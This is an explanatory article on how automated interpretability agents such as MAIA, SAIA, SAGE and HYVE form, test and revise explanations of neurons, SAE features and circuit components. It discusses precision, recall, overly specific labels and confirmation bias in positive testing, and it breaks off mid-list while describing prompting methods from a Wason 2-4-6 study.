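# How automated interpretability agents form, test and revise explanations of what a model depends on

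## What these agents explain and what a correct explanation is

An automated interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another neural network, the subject model, and explains in words what that network responds to. Interpretability researchers have long done this by hand. They look at what activates some part of a network, guess at a rule, test the rule on new inputs, and guess again. The work is slow, and even a language model now considered small has hundreds of thousands of parts. The agent does all of these steps itself, including choosing what to try next.

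Attribute reliance is a change in a model's score caused by a property of the input other than the thing the model should recognise. For example, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an image model that detects vases and scores them higher when they hold flowers. The model uses an ordinary object detector for the vase and a second detector for the flowers, and it lowers the score if the second detector finds no flowers. The agent can't see these components. It can only submit images and read the scores, and from these it should produce an explanation something like "prefers vases with flowers in them".

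The artificial vase model is useful because Li and colleagues planted the dependence themselves, so they know the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for an ordinary model. The same agent reported that YOLOv8, an object detector used in driving settings, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and a finding like that has to be judged by the experiments behind it.

### Output scores, neurons, features and circuit components

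The unit is the part of the subject model under study. For the vase detector, the unit is a single output score. The detector's makers designed that score to indicate whether an image contains a vase, so the agent investigates what else affects it.

A neuron is one of the many numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output, and nobody designs it to detect anything in particular. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron in a scene classifier that responds to patches of grass only when they are near animals, and another neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) tested their agent on artificial neurons modeled on this variety. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two (trains or instruments), and some to a concept only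 when another is present (a dog, but only with a leash).

Neurons that mix unrelated things are hard to describe, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get past them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity at one layer of the subject model as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock. Each direction in the stock is an SAE feature. If $x$ is the layer's activity, then in the version that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out, the SAE computes feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

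$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so most entries of $f$ are zero for any given input. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

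Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features of this kind from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The training objective doesn't specify what each feature means, so somebody has to work that out afterwards. An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the information is absent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that an SAE may spread one concept over several features, or that a specialised feature may activate in place of a broader one on some inputs.

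A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a particular task. Its components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. The classic example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early language model, should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into 7 classes. Two of the classes, as described in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), are name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong one.

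An explanation of a circuit component describes its role in a computation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-layer model that outputs, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP in the first layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. An agent that explains this circuit has to find both roles and say what the whole circuit computes.

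### An explanation as a set of inputs

An explanation of a score, neuron or feature picks out a set of inputs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made this idea precise in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat an explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" as the set of all strings that fit it, and the claim about a neuron as "active on every one of these strings and on no others". The set is infinite because there are endless ways to refer to a year such as 2002, so in practice they test a finite sample.

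An explanation of a unit is correct if the inputs it describes are the same inputs that make the unit respond. It is too specific if it covers only some of those inputs, and too broad if it also covers inputs that leave the unit inactive (or, for a score, low). An explanation can have both faults at once, missing some of the right inputs and including some wrong ones.

Two fractions measure the mismatch. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the explanation on which the unit does respond. Recall is the share of the inputs that make the unit respond which the explanation covers. Imagine 100 photographs of vases, 40 of them with flowers, and a detector that gives a high score to exactly those 40:

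| Explanation | Photos covered | High-scoring among them | Precision | Recall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vases holding flowers | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | correct |
| Vases holding roses | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | too specific |
| Vases | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | too broad |
| Ceramic vases | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | partly overlapping |

Precision alone would accept "vases holding roses" as an explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows more generally that randomly deleting a share of a concept's labels does not change precision, because the hits and false alarms shrink in proportion. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does fall. But F1 also depends on the mix of test inputs, so an explanation's score means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used. On the photographs above, "vases" scores 0.57 and "vases holding roses" scores 0.40.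 If only 20 of the hundred vases held flowers, and 5 of those held roses, the scores would be 0.33 and 0.40, reversing the ranking.

Real labels go wrong in all of these ways. Han and colleagues examined a feature in the language model Qwen3-4b that was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Their agent tried "won't" and "don't" and got no activation at all. The feature responds to the ending of "can't", so the label was too broad. *NeuronScope* (2026) compares two descriptions of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier method ties the neuron to particular U.S. names, while the newer description covers towns, cities and populated places anywhere in the world. If the newer description is right, the older one was too specific.

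*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature first labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the label became informal French in troubleshooting contexts. The first label wrongly includes English sentences and probably misses French ones that have nothing to do with knowing or understanding.

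Units respond by degrees, so someone has to choose how much activation counts as a response. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. The 2022 paper on visual features puts the cutoff at the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations. A neuron that fires strongly for roses and faintly for tulips would have a different correct explanation under each rule. The picture of two sets does not fit circuit components well, and Khan and colleagues instead compare the agent's description of each component's role with the role it has by construction.

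### Correlation and dependence

An explanation can match exactly the inputs that get a response and still name the wrong property. Suppose that in some collection every photograph of a vase with flowers was taken in daylight, and every photograph of an empty vase at night. "Vases in daylight" would then have the same precision and recall as "vases holding flowers", because both properties correlate with the response. Dependence is a stronger claim than correlation. It means that changing the property while holding the rest fixed changes the response. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires taking the flowers out of a daylight picture or putting some into a night one. Li and colleagues' low-scoring test pictures still contain the target object for the same reason, since a picture with no vase would get a low score under either explanation.

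So far, we have considered how a unit depends on the input. Whether the rest of the network depends on the unit is a separate question, and Huang and colleagues distinguish the information a neuron encodes from the information the model uses. Their test gives the model a prompt like "The year after 2023 is", but replaces the neuron's value with the one it had for a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer with the year after that different year. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent the same kind of tool for circuit components, called activation patching.

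The inputs that activate a feature can differ in meaning from the outputs it promotes. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to say "cute" or "lovely". Calling it a "cat feature" describes only its input, and calling it a "cute feature" describes only its output. Among the features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had different meanings at the input and the output. An explanation that perfectly predicts when a feature activates can therefore leave out what the feature does, or be wrong if someone reads it as a description of that effect.

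An intervention on a unit can change a model's answer and still suggest a false mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample in which researchers edit a direction that combines two parts. One part tracks the concept but has no path to the output, and the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes the signal from the first part to the second, changing the model's answer through a route the model was not using before. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test a description of what activates a feature on unseen inputs, including hard negatives. For a claim about mechanism, they also ask for checks on alternative pathways.

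### From captions to agents

Early automatic labels for neurons came from fixed lists of concepts. In 2022, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, which wrote free-text descriptions instead. MILAN took a vision neuron's exemplars, the 15 images that activated it most strongly, and described what the active regions had in common, using a model trained on human descriptions of such regions. A year later, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in a similar way from text. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 but conceded that even the high-scoring ones might fail on unfamiliar text, "since they are simply describing a correlation". These are one-shot explanations, written in a single pass from fixed evidence with no experiments afterwards. Bills and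 colleagues also tried having GPT-4 propose counterexamples and revise its explanations, which raised the scores, and they hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as a researcher does.

In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built the first agent of that sort, a language model with black-box access to a function. It chose inputs, observed the outputs and updated its description as it went. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues' MAIA applied the approach to neurons in real vision models, with tools for making and editing images, but people still had to steer it away from confirming its own guesses or concluding too much from a few samples. In 2025, Li and colleagues' SAIA, the agent of the vase example, added a step that tests the finished conclusion on new images and reopens the investigation if the scores don't support it. SAGE, from the same year, does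 something similar for SAE features. In 2026, Khan and colleagues' HYVE extended the loop to circuit components, and Liu and colleagues' DAFI extended it to both the input and output sides of a feature.

### The order of the work

The systems differ in their details but follow the same sequence, which the vase detector illustrates. The agent first gathers evidence, typically the photographs with the highest scores. Suppose most of these show flowers, ceramic and a sunny room. The agent writes down hypotheses, preferably several, since each of those properties could explain the scores. Then it designs tests to distinguish between them, such as the same vase with and without flowers, or flowers in a glass vase in a dark room. If the dark room makes no difference, the agent rules out sunlight. If tulips work as well as roses, it broadens any explanation that mentions roses. After each revision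 it runs more tests, until a stopping rule ends the run because the predictions are good enough or the budget is gone. The last step is to check whether the final explanation is true, ideally on pictures that were not used to form or revise it and, where someone planted the dependence, against the known answer.

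## Gathering evidence and writing the first hypotheses

An agent starts with its instructions, a way to run the subject model and, in most systems, a few inputs that the unit responds to strongly. It uses these to write its first list of hypotheses, which it then tests. A property missing from the list will come up later only if a test result happens to point to it.

### What the agent can do with images

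MAIA, the agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues built for image models, acts by writing short Python programs. It writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the agent reads the resulting scores and images before it writes the next one. SAIA, the later agent of the vase example, has nearly the same tools:

| Action | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Score images | The unit's response to each image (for a neuron, MAIA also sees the most active region) |
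| Fetch exemplars | The 15 images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, with the highest responses |
| Generate images | New pictures made from written prompts |
| Edit images | The original picture and a version changed as instructed |
| Describe or summarise images | A text about each image, or about what a group of images shares |
| Log results | A record of images, scores and notes for use in later experiments |

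The documentation that Li and colleagues give SAIA shows how to combine these. One example generates pictures of a landscape with a tree and a river, edits them into autumn, spring and winter versions, and scores them all. If the edits change nothing else, any difference in score comes from the season. Another example edits the highest-scoring exemplar to show it at night, in daytime and in snow.

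MAIA often fetches the exemplars first. This is sensible, because starting with generated images would require some prior idea of what to draw.

An agent that has hypothesized that a detector responds to flowers may notice flowers in every high-scoring picture. To limit this bias, MAIA can give the pictures to a new copy of its language model, without any record of the earlier experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used this tool after earlier hypotheses had failed or when the pictures combined many things.

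The image tools also limit what the agent can find out. SAIA's documentation warns against editing instructions that begin with "remove" and recommends replacements. To take flowers out of a vase, the agent may have to replace them with another object, which could also affect the score. The image generator almost always draws a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. If the agent is studying a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man, almost every picture gets a high score, and the agent has few if any pictures of women for comparison.

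Li and colleagues tested this case by controlling how often the generator drew a man, from never to always. SAIA found the reliance at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often. In a second test, they blanked half of the agent's prompts, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. When the generator doesn't follow a prompt, SAIA usually edits an exemplar instead or leaves the bad pictures out of its analysis.

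### Exemplars, existing labels and probes

For a text model, the exemplars are passages of text. SAGE, an agent built by Han and colleagues, starts from the 10 passages that activate a feature most strongly. It gets them from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores activating texts and labels for SAE features, so it doesn't have to search for them itself.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent can start from a user's hypothesis, an existing label or a set of exemplars. An existing label can be wrong, as it was for the feature that turned out to respond to informal French, so InterpAgent tests it like any other candidate hypothesis.

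All of these starting points require a feature that someone has already chosen, but often a researcher has only a question, such as which features respond to Spanish. A second part of InterpAgent, called FeatureFinder, searches for features that fit such a question. It takes groups of prompts, for example in different languages, and records how strongly every feature responds to each prompt. It then tests whether each feature responds more strongly to prompts inside one group than to those outside it, correcting for the large number of features tested. It discards small effects, ranks the remaining features, and has a language model screen them for relevance. Most candidates fail the screening. For the Romance languages, FeatureFinder proposed 2,453 features and the screening kept 18.

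The choice of groups limits what this search can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran it on the neurons of a small model trained on Python code, with single-quoted and double-quoted strings as separate groups. The search missed a neuron that a manual analysis had already found. This neuron fires on both kinds of quotation mark, so it doesn't separate the groups.

A later filter carries a similar risk. Before InterpAgent writes any hypothesis, it uses a language model to judge whether the feature relates to one of the topics under study, and it abandons the feature if it does not. This saves effort, but a feature may separate Spanish prompts from the rest for an unexpected reason, and the filter could discard it before the agent finds that reason.

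DAFI, Liu and colleagues' agent, can work without stored passages. It takes the tokens in the language model's vocabulary, a finite list of words and pieces of words, and inserts them one at a time into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. It records which tokens activate the feature, and it can change the template if the context seems to matter.

Liu and colleagues compared this probing with Neuronpedia's stored passages as sources of hypotheses for 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. To score each hypothesis, they had a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets of prompts. Before refinement, hypotheses from stored passages scored 82.1 and those from probing scored 72.7, a gap that refinement later narrowed.

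One likely reason for the lower start is that the probing began with a single template, in which the token stands alone at the beginning of the text. Some features need more context. For example, one feature responds to the ending of "can't" only when it follows "can". In a real passage the agent sees the whole word at once, but when probing it must first suspect that the preceding token matters and then change the template.

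Probing has the advantage of covering the whole vocabulary, including tokens that are rare in a given collection of text. Liu and colleagues show a case where it found activating tokens missing from the available passages. Probing also takes less computation for a single feature. It required the model to process 0.59 million token positions, including an average amount of follow-up, compared with 4.72 million for a pass through the text collection.

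However, one pass through the collection yields exemplars for every feature. If each feature needed its own 0.59 million positions of probing, probing eight features would take as much computation as that one pass. The break-even number would be higher if several features could share the first run through the vocabulary.

So stored exemplars are the better starting point when they already exist or when someone wants to explain thousands of features. Probing is better for explaining a few features in a model that nobody has scanned, and an agent can also use it to check whether the exemplars left something out. Exemplars can mislead, since they show only the strongest responses and can contain properties that just happen to occur together. Image agents have no close equivalent of vocabulary probing, because there is no finite list of images to run through.

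### What the instructions steer the agent towards

Two agents with the same exemplars can write different hypotheses because their makers told them to look for different things. Li and colleagues tell SAIA that its task is to reveal biases in a classifier. After each experiment it should first summarise what the high-scoring images have in common, without being influenced by its earlier hypotheses. It should then write a numbered list of hypotheses and test every one. The instructions name four categories of bias:

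- contextual, such as the setting of the object
- demographic, such as the race, gender or age of the people shown
- technical, such as lighting, angle, scale or image quality
- spurious, meaning correlations between the object and unrelated features

They also contain two sample answers, a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers a beach.

These instructions make the agent less likely to omit changes to the background or lighting. They also steer it towards properties that a person can easily name and draw, and away from others, such as a fine texture with no common name. Because the instructions require the agent to find a bias, they give it little reason to conclude that there isn't one.

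Li and colleagues planted dependences in their test models, mostly on colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of people. SAIA's categories and sample answers come close to listing these. Success on these models is therefore weaker evidence that SAIA would find a kind of property its makers hadn't anticipated.

SAIA's findings on ordinary models mostly fit the same categories: crosswalks for pedestrians, traditional laboratories for scientists, rear and 45-degree views for cyclists. Image models may depend on such things more than on others, or the agent may have found them because it was looking there. A run without the categories would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report one. They acknowledge that the agent's language model has its own biases, which may narrow the range of hypotheses it generates. They suggest this as one reason SAIA did worse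 on planted dependences that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man.

Khan and colleagues took the opposite approach with HYVE, their agent for explaining circuit components. They sort components into five roles, including indicators, which mark a property of the input, and aggregators, which combine information across positions. They don't show HYVE these roles until it has finished testing its hypotheses. They expected that showing the roles earlier would make its descriptions fit the roles better but restrict its reasoning to the available labels. They also point out that someone explaining a new circuit wouldn't have a list of roles.

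HYVE must make observations before it writes a hypothesis. It first writes an observation plan, which states the goal, the steps, the internal values it needs and the pattern it expects to see. It then writes and runs code to carry out the plan, with up to five attempts if the code fails, and summarises the result in words. The expected pattern means that the agent starts with a guess, but because the plan records that guess, the agent can compare it with what it found.

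In the model that computes the running fraction of "x", the agent observed that the output of the first-layer MLP differed in size between "x" and other letters. It proposed that the MLP detects "x", which is correct and follows directly from the observation. In another run, on a model that multiplies each number by the length of the sequence, the agent observed that the most active neurons in an MLP changed with position. It then proposed that the MLP applies a non-linear transformation to each token. This hypothesis has little to do with position and doesn't mention the sequence length, which the MLP computes.

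Khan and colleagues rated how well the first hypotheses for 17 components followed from the observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. Hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.94, while those from Qwen-3-Coder, a smaller open model, averaged 1.41. Qwen-3-Coder often made a valid but generic observation and then added unsupported details, such as specific functions for single neurons. The ratings measure only whether a hypothesis follows from the observations, so a highly rated hypothesis can still be false.

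The observation stage seems to improve the final result. When Khan and colleagues removed it, HYVE described the whole circuit's task correctly less often with all four language models. The share of correct descriptions fell from 0.75 to 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.63 to 0.59 with GPT-5.4. They didn't test a version that was given the roles from the start, so they argue for hiding the roles without experimental evidence.

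An agent's instructions also affect how narrow its first hypotheses are. Han and colleagues prompt SAGE to list the patterns in the 10 passages and then write 4 specific hypotheses, such as "English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words", or Python import statements rather than programming in general. The hypotheses should be of different kinds, covering word forms, topics and sentence structure, and at least one should be about what does not activate the feature. SAGE therefore has to propose a limit on what the feature responds to before it runs a test. Asking for specific hypotheses can make them too narrow if the passages happen to show only part of what the feature responds to.

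### One hypothesis or several

The system described in *NeuronScope* has a language model read the passages that activate a neuron and write a long explanation that keeps every plausible cue. It then splits this explanation into single conditions, each a full sentence beginning "This neuron activates when" or similar. It converts the sentences into vectors that represent their meaning, groups vectors that lie close together, and keeps the most central sentence of each group as a separate hypothesis to refine.

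A worked example in *NeuronScope* shows both the use and the danger of splitting and grouping explanations. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the system began with three long explanations. The first was about words like "calculate" and "compute", the second about the beginnings of comments and code lines, and the third about faulty or unfinished code. The system split these into 16 conditions, then grouped the conditions into 6 hypotheses. None of the 6 mentions calculation, which was the only subject of the first explanation. That explanation may have been wrong, but the system dropped it before testing it against the neuron.

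The grouping step also compares sentences with each other, not with the neuron's activity, so two differently worded conditions can end up in separate groups even if the neuron responds to them in the same way. The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, but those counts may partly reflect how the language model phrased its explanations.

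The main reason to write several hypotheses is that a few exemplars usually share several properties, such as the flowers and sunny rooms in the vase pictures. Another reason is that some units have more than one meaning. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature for which InterpAgent started with two hypotheses from different sources, one about code and equations and one about medical research. Both ranked above the four hypotheses it wrote later, and the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning. If it had started with only one of the two, it could easily have missed the other.

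More hypotheses also cost more to test, and later ones tend to repeat earlier ones. Han and colleagues varied the number that SAGE writes at the start and measured how well its final explanations predicted activations, as a correlation between predicted and actual values:

| Initial hypotheses | Correlation | Tokens used per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.648 | 26,500 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 26,500 |
| 15 | 0.667 | 31,500 |

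The whole range is less than 0.02, so a longer list helped little. Han and colleagues recommend 10 hypotheses and call that their default, although they give the number as 4 in their experimental set-up. They didn't test a list with only one hypothesis here, which would have been the most informative comparison.

HYVE works with one hypothesis at a time. If a test refutes it, the agent writes another, taking the failed one into account, up to a total of three per component. This is reasonable for circuit components, where each test requires writing and debugging code that changes the model's internal activity. But a poor first guess uses up one of the three attempts, and the agent has no rival hypothesis to help it choose a more revealing test.

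A long list of hypotheses is useful only if they differ. Li and colleagues tried to measure this for SAIA. They used CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common space, to convert every hypothesis the agent wrote about their 130 test models into a vector. They then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of hypotheses about the same model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the correct descriptions of the 130 models. They conclude that SAIA explores a wide range of explanations.

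SAIA's hypotheses about one model all concern the same object, while the correct descriptions concern different objects, such as buses, dogs and vases, as well as different attributes. The hypotheses should therefore be more alike than the descriptions, but they came out less alike. This could mean that SAIA's ideas are very varied. It could also come from wording, since free-form hypotheses may differ in length and phrasing more than descriptions that the benchmark's makers wrote to a pattern. Similarity values so close to zero are also surprising for English sentences about the same object.

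The measure also pools hypotheses from every round, so it doesn't isolate the first list. A list of irrelevant guesses would also score well. Li and colleagues could instead have counted how often the first list included the right property for the planted models, where the answer is known. That would show whether SAIA mostly chooses among its first ideas in later rounds or has to come up with new ones.

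## Why first explanations are often too specific, and sometimes too broad

An agent's first explanation nearly always fits the exemplars, because the agent wrote it while looking at them, but this fit doesn't rule out many alternatives. If every exemplar is a vase of red roses in a sunny kitchen, "vases with red roses", "vases with flowers" and "vases" all fit equally well. Several properties of the evidence, and of the tests that agents tend to choose, favour the narrower explanations. Language models tend to give the broader ones when they write a short label in one pass and never test it.

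### Exemplars come from the top of the range

A unit can respond to thousands of inputs, but the agent usually sees only the 10 or 15 that activate it most strongly. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked explanations of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B by hand and collected activations over 30 million tokens of text. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand would fire 30,000 times in that much text, so 10 passages would show one activation in 3,000. They found that the strongest activations often look clean and suggest a single pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier.

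Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* mentions a language-model neuron for the Titanic. The neuron also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the era. Someone who saw only the passages that activate it most strongly would write "the Titanic", and a tester who counts every activation above zero would call that explanation too specific, even if both did their jobs well.

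### Exemplars share properties that don't matter

Suppose that 80% of a detector's high-scoring photographs show a sunny room, although light has no effect on the score. If an agent draws ten of these photographs at random, the chance that all ten show a sunny room is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If twenty irrelevant properties each appear in 80% of the high-scoring photographs, on average about two of them will appear in all ten by luck. The agent cannot tell these from the property that matters just by looking at the ten photographs.

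Real exemplars are probably worse than a random draw, since the highest-scoring pictures tend to resemble each other. Which irrelevant properties they share also depends on the dataset they came from. The explanation of a neuron therefore changes with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list among the reasons researchers moved away from studying single neurons.

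An explanation can even name a property that the passages happen to share and miss the one the feature responds to. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined explanations from Delphi, a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI that shows a language model some activating passages and asks it for the pattern. Delphi explained one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. Presumably the passages contained many phrases like "on TV", where "on" appears next to the noun that activates the feature.

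### A unit that responds to A or B gets explained as A

Some units respond to two or more kinds of input. If 90% of a unit's strong responses are to A and 10% are to B, ten exemplars drawn at random from them will contain no B about 35% of the time. If the agent instead fetches the strongest responses first, and B always produces weaker responses than A, it will see no B until it has gone through all the A's.

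For one feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'". A human expert who could try out new prompts found that the feature also responds to "thus" in "thus far" and to "to" in "to date". Delphi's explanation was therefore too specific, but an automated test did not detect this. In the test, a language model uses the explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature. Delphi's explanation scored 97.5%, and the expert's fuller one scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra qualifications confuse the predicting model.

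Rare alternatives also occur in neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "Tornado".

Adding B to the explanation isn't always the right fix, because A and B may both be instances of something more general. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as an example of a neuron that detects two unrelated things. Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper that made it famous, now argues that it detects a V shape instead. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, flames and the pointed faces of foxes also excite the neuron, while round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it. If this is right, "cats or cars" was too specific because it listed two examples of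 what the neuron detects and left out the shape they share.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of how much researchers understand. These objections concern the essay's general claims about neural networks, so the V-shape reading could be correct even if they are valid. It could be tested directly by showing the neuron V shapes that look nothing like a cat or a car, and cats and cars with round outlines.

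### Positive tests cannot expose an explanation that is too specific

An agent could correct all of these mistakes later, but only if it runs the right experiments. Let $T$ be the set of inputs that make the unit respond, and let $H$ be the set that the explanation covers. A positive test uses an input from $H$, where the explanation predicts a response, and a negative test uses an input from outside $H$, where it predicts none.

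Suppose the explanation is too specific and otherwise accurate, so that $H$ is a proper subset of $T$. Every input in $H$ is then also in $T$:

$$x \in H \;\Rightarrow\; x \in T$$

So every positive test gets the response that the explanation predicts, no matter how many the agent runs. The explanation is wrong only on the inputs in $T \setminus H$, which make the unit respond although the explanation leaves them out. Only a negative test can use those inputs, because they are outside $H$.

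The same argument works in reverse for an explanation that is too broad. If $T$ is a proper subset of $H$, every negative test succeeds, because an input outside $H$ is also outside $T$. The mistakes are all in $H \setminus T$, and only a positive test can find them. If the two sets partly overlap, both kinds of test can fail. (All of this assumes that the scores are free of noise and that the test inputs really contain what the agent asked for.)

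Suppose a detector gives high scores to vases that hold a plant of any kind, and low scores to other vases. The agent's hypothesis is "vases with red roses". It tests ten vases of red roses, which all score high, and ten empty vases, which all score low. An explanation's predictiveness score is the share of new test inputs on which it correctly predicts a high or low response, so this hypothesis scores 20 out of 20.

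Now replace five of the empty vases with three vases of tulips and two of ferns. The hypothesis predicts low scores for these, since they aren't red roses, but the detector gives them high scores. The predictiveness score falls to 15 out of 20. Neither the detector nor the hypothesis has changed. Other explanations would have done as follows on the same two sets of pictures:

| Explanation | With ten empty vases | With five empty, three tulips, two ferns |
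|---|---|---|
| Vases with red roses | 20/20 | 15/20 |
| Vases with flowers | 20/20 | 18/20 |
| Vases with any plant | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Vases with anything in them | 20/20 | 20/20 |

The original tests can't distinguish between any of the four explanations. The ten negative tests don't help because an empty vase differs from a vase of red roses in too many ways at once, so every explanation in the table predicts a low score for it. The tulips and ferns are useful because the explanations predict different scores for them. But they still can't distinguish the correct explanation from one that is too broad. That would take something like a vase full of pencils.

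An agent can generate positive tests directly from its explanation, for example by asking the image generator for red roses in a vase. If the explanation is too broad, a handful of these tests will usually expose it. The label "vases" from the table in the first section had a precision of 0.40, so the chance that five randomly chosen vases would all score high is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. Negative tests are harder to choose because nearly everything lies outside "vases with red roses". Pictures of bicycles, offices and empty vases would all get low scores. To discover that the explanation is too specific, the agent has to guess which few of the excluded inputs might score high. This is a reason to expect that overly specific explanations will survive testing more often than overly broad ones, even if the agent runs equal numbers of both kinds of test.

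In SAGE, Han and colleagues use a testing procedure that can favour explanations that are too specific. For each hypothesis, a language model writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right. SAGE accepts the hypothesis if the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted. This is a positive test, so a hypothesis that is too specific will pass it. SAGE is partly protected because it tests several hypotheses in parallel and can combine the ones it accepts. For example, it may end up with a description that covers both "roses" and "tulips", but only if both were among the hypotheses it tested.

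### Confirmation bias in language models

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents favour positive tests, using a version of a 1960 psychology experiment. In the original, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The experimenter said only whether each triple fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples like 8-10-12 will hear "yes" every time. Trying 1-5-40 would immediately show that the guess is too narrow, because that triple also fits the rule.

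Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right with their first announcement. These six had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fit it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models the same kind of game. Each game starts with a triple that satisfies four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, (−9, 55, −71) contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of three. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule. To classify the tests, they had a language model translate each guess into a short program, which they ran on the proposed triple. Each model played 80 games.

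The experiment covered eleven set-ups. Three of the models appeared twice, once with a reasoning mode and once without. With the plain instructions, the models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. In every set-up, they proposed more triples that fit their guess than broke it. The ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting tests ranged from 0.14, or about one guess-breaking test in eight, to 0.72. Models tended to find the rule more often in set-ups with higher ratios.

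That correlation did not hold when Jhaveri and colleagues switched on reasoning mode in the three Qwen3 models. All three found the rule more often, but their ratios fell. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio dropped from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the models draw better conclusions from the tests they ran. So a tendency to run positive tests is only one factor in whether a model finds the rule.

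Changing the instructions gives better evidence about cause. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two methods that psychologists had developed for people:

- Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one property of its previous triple and construct a new triple that is opposite in that respect.
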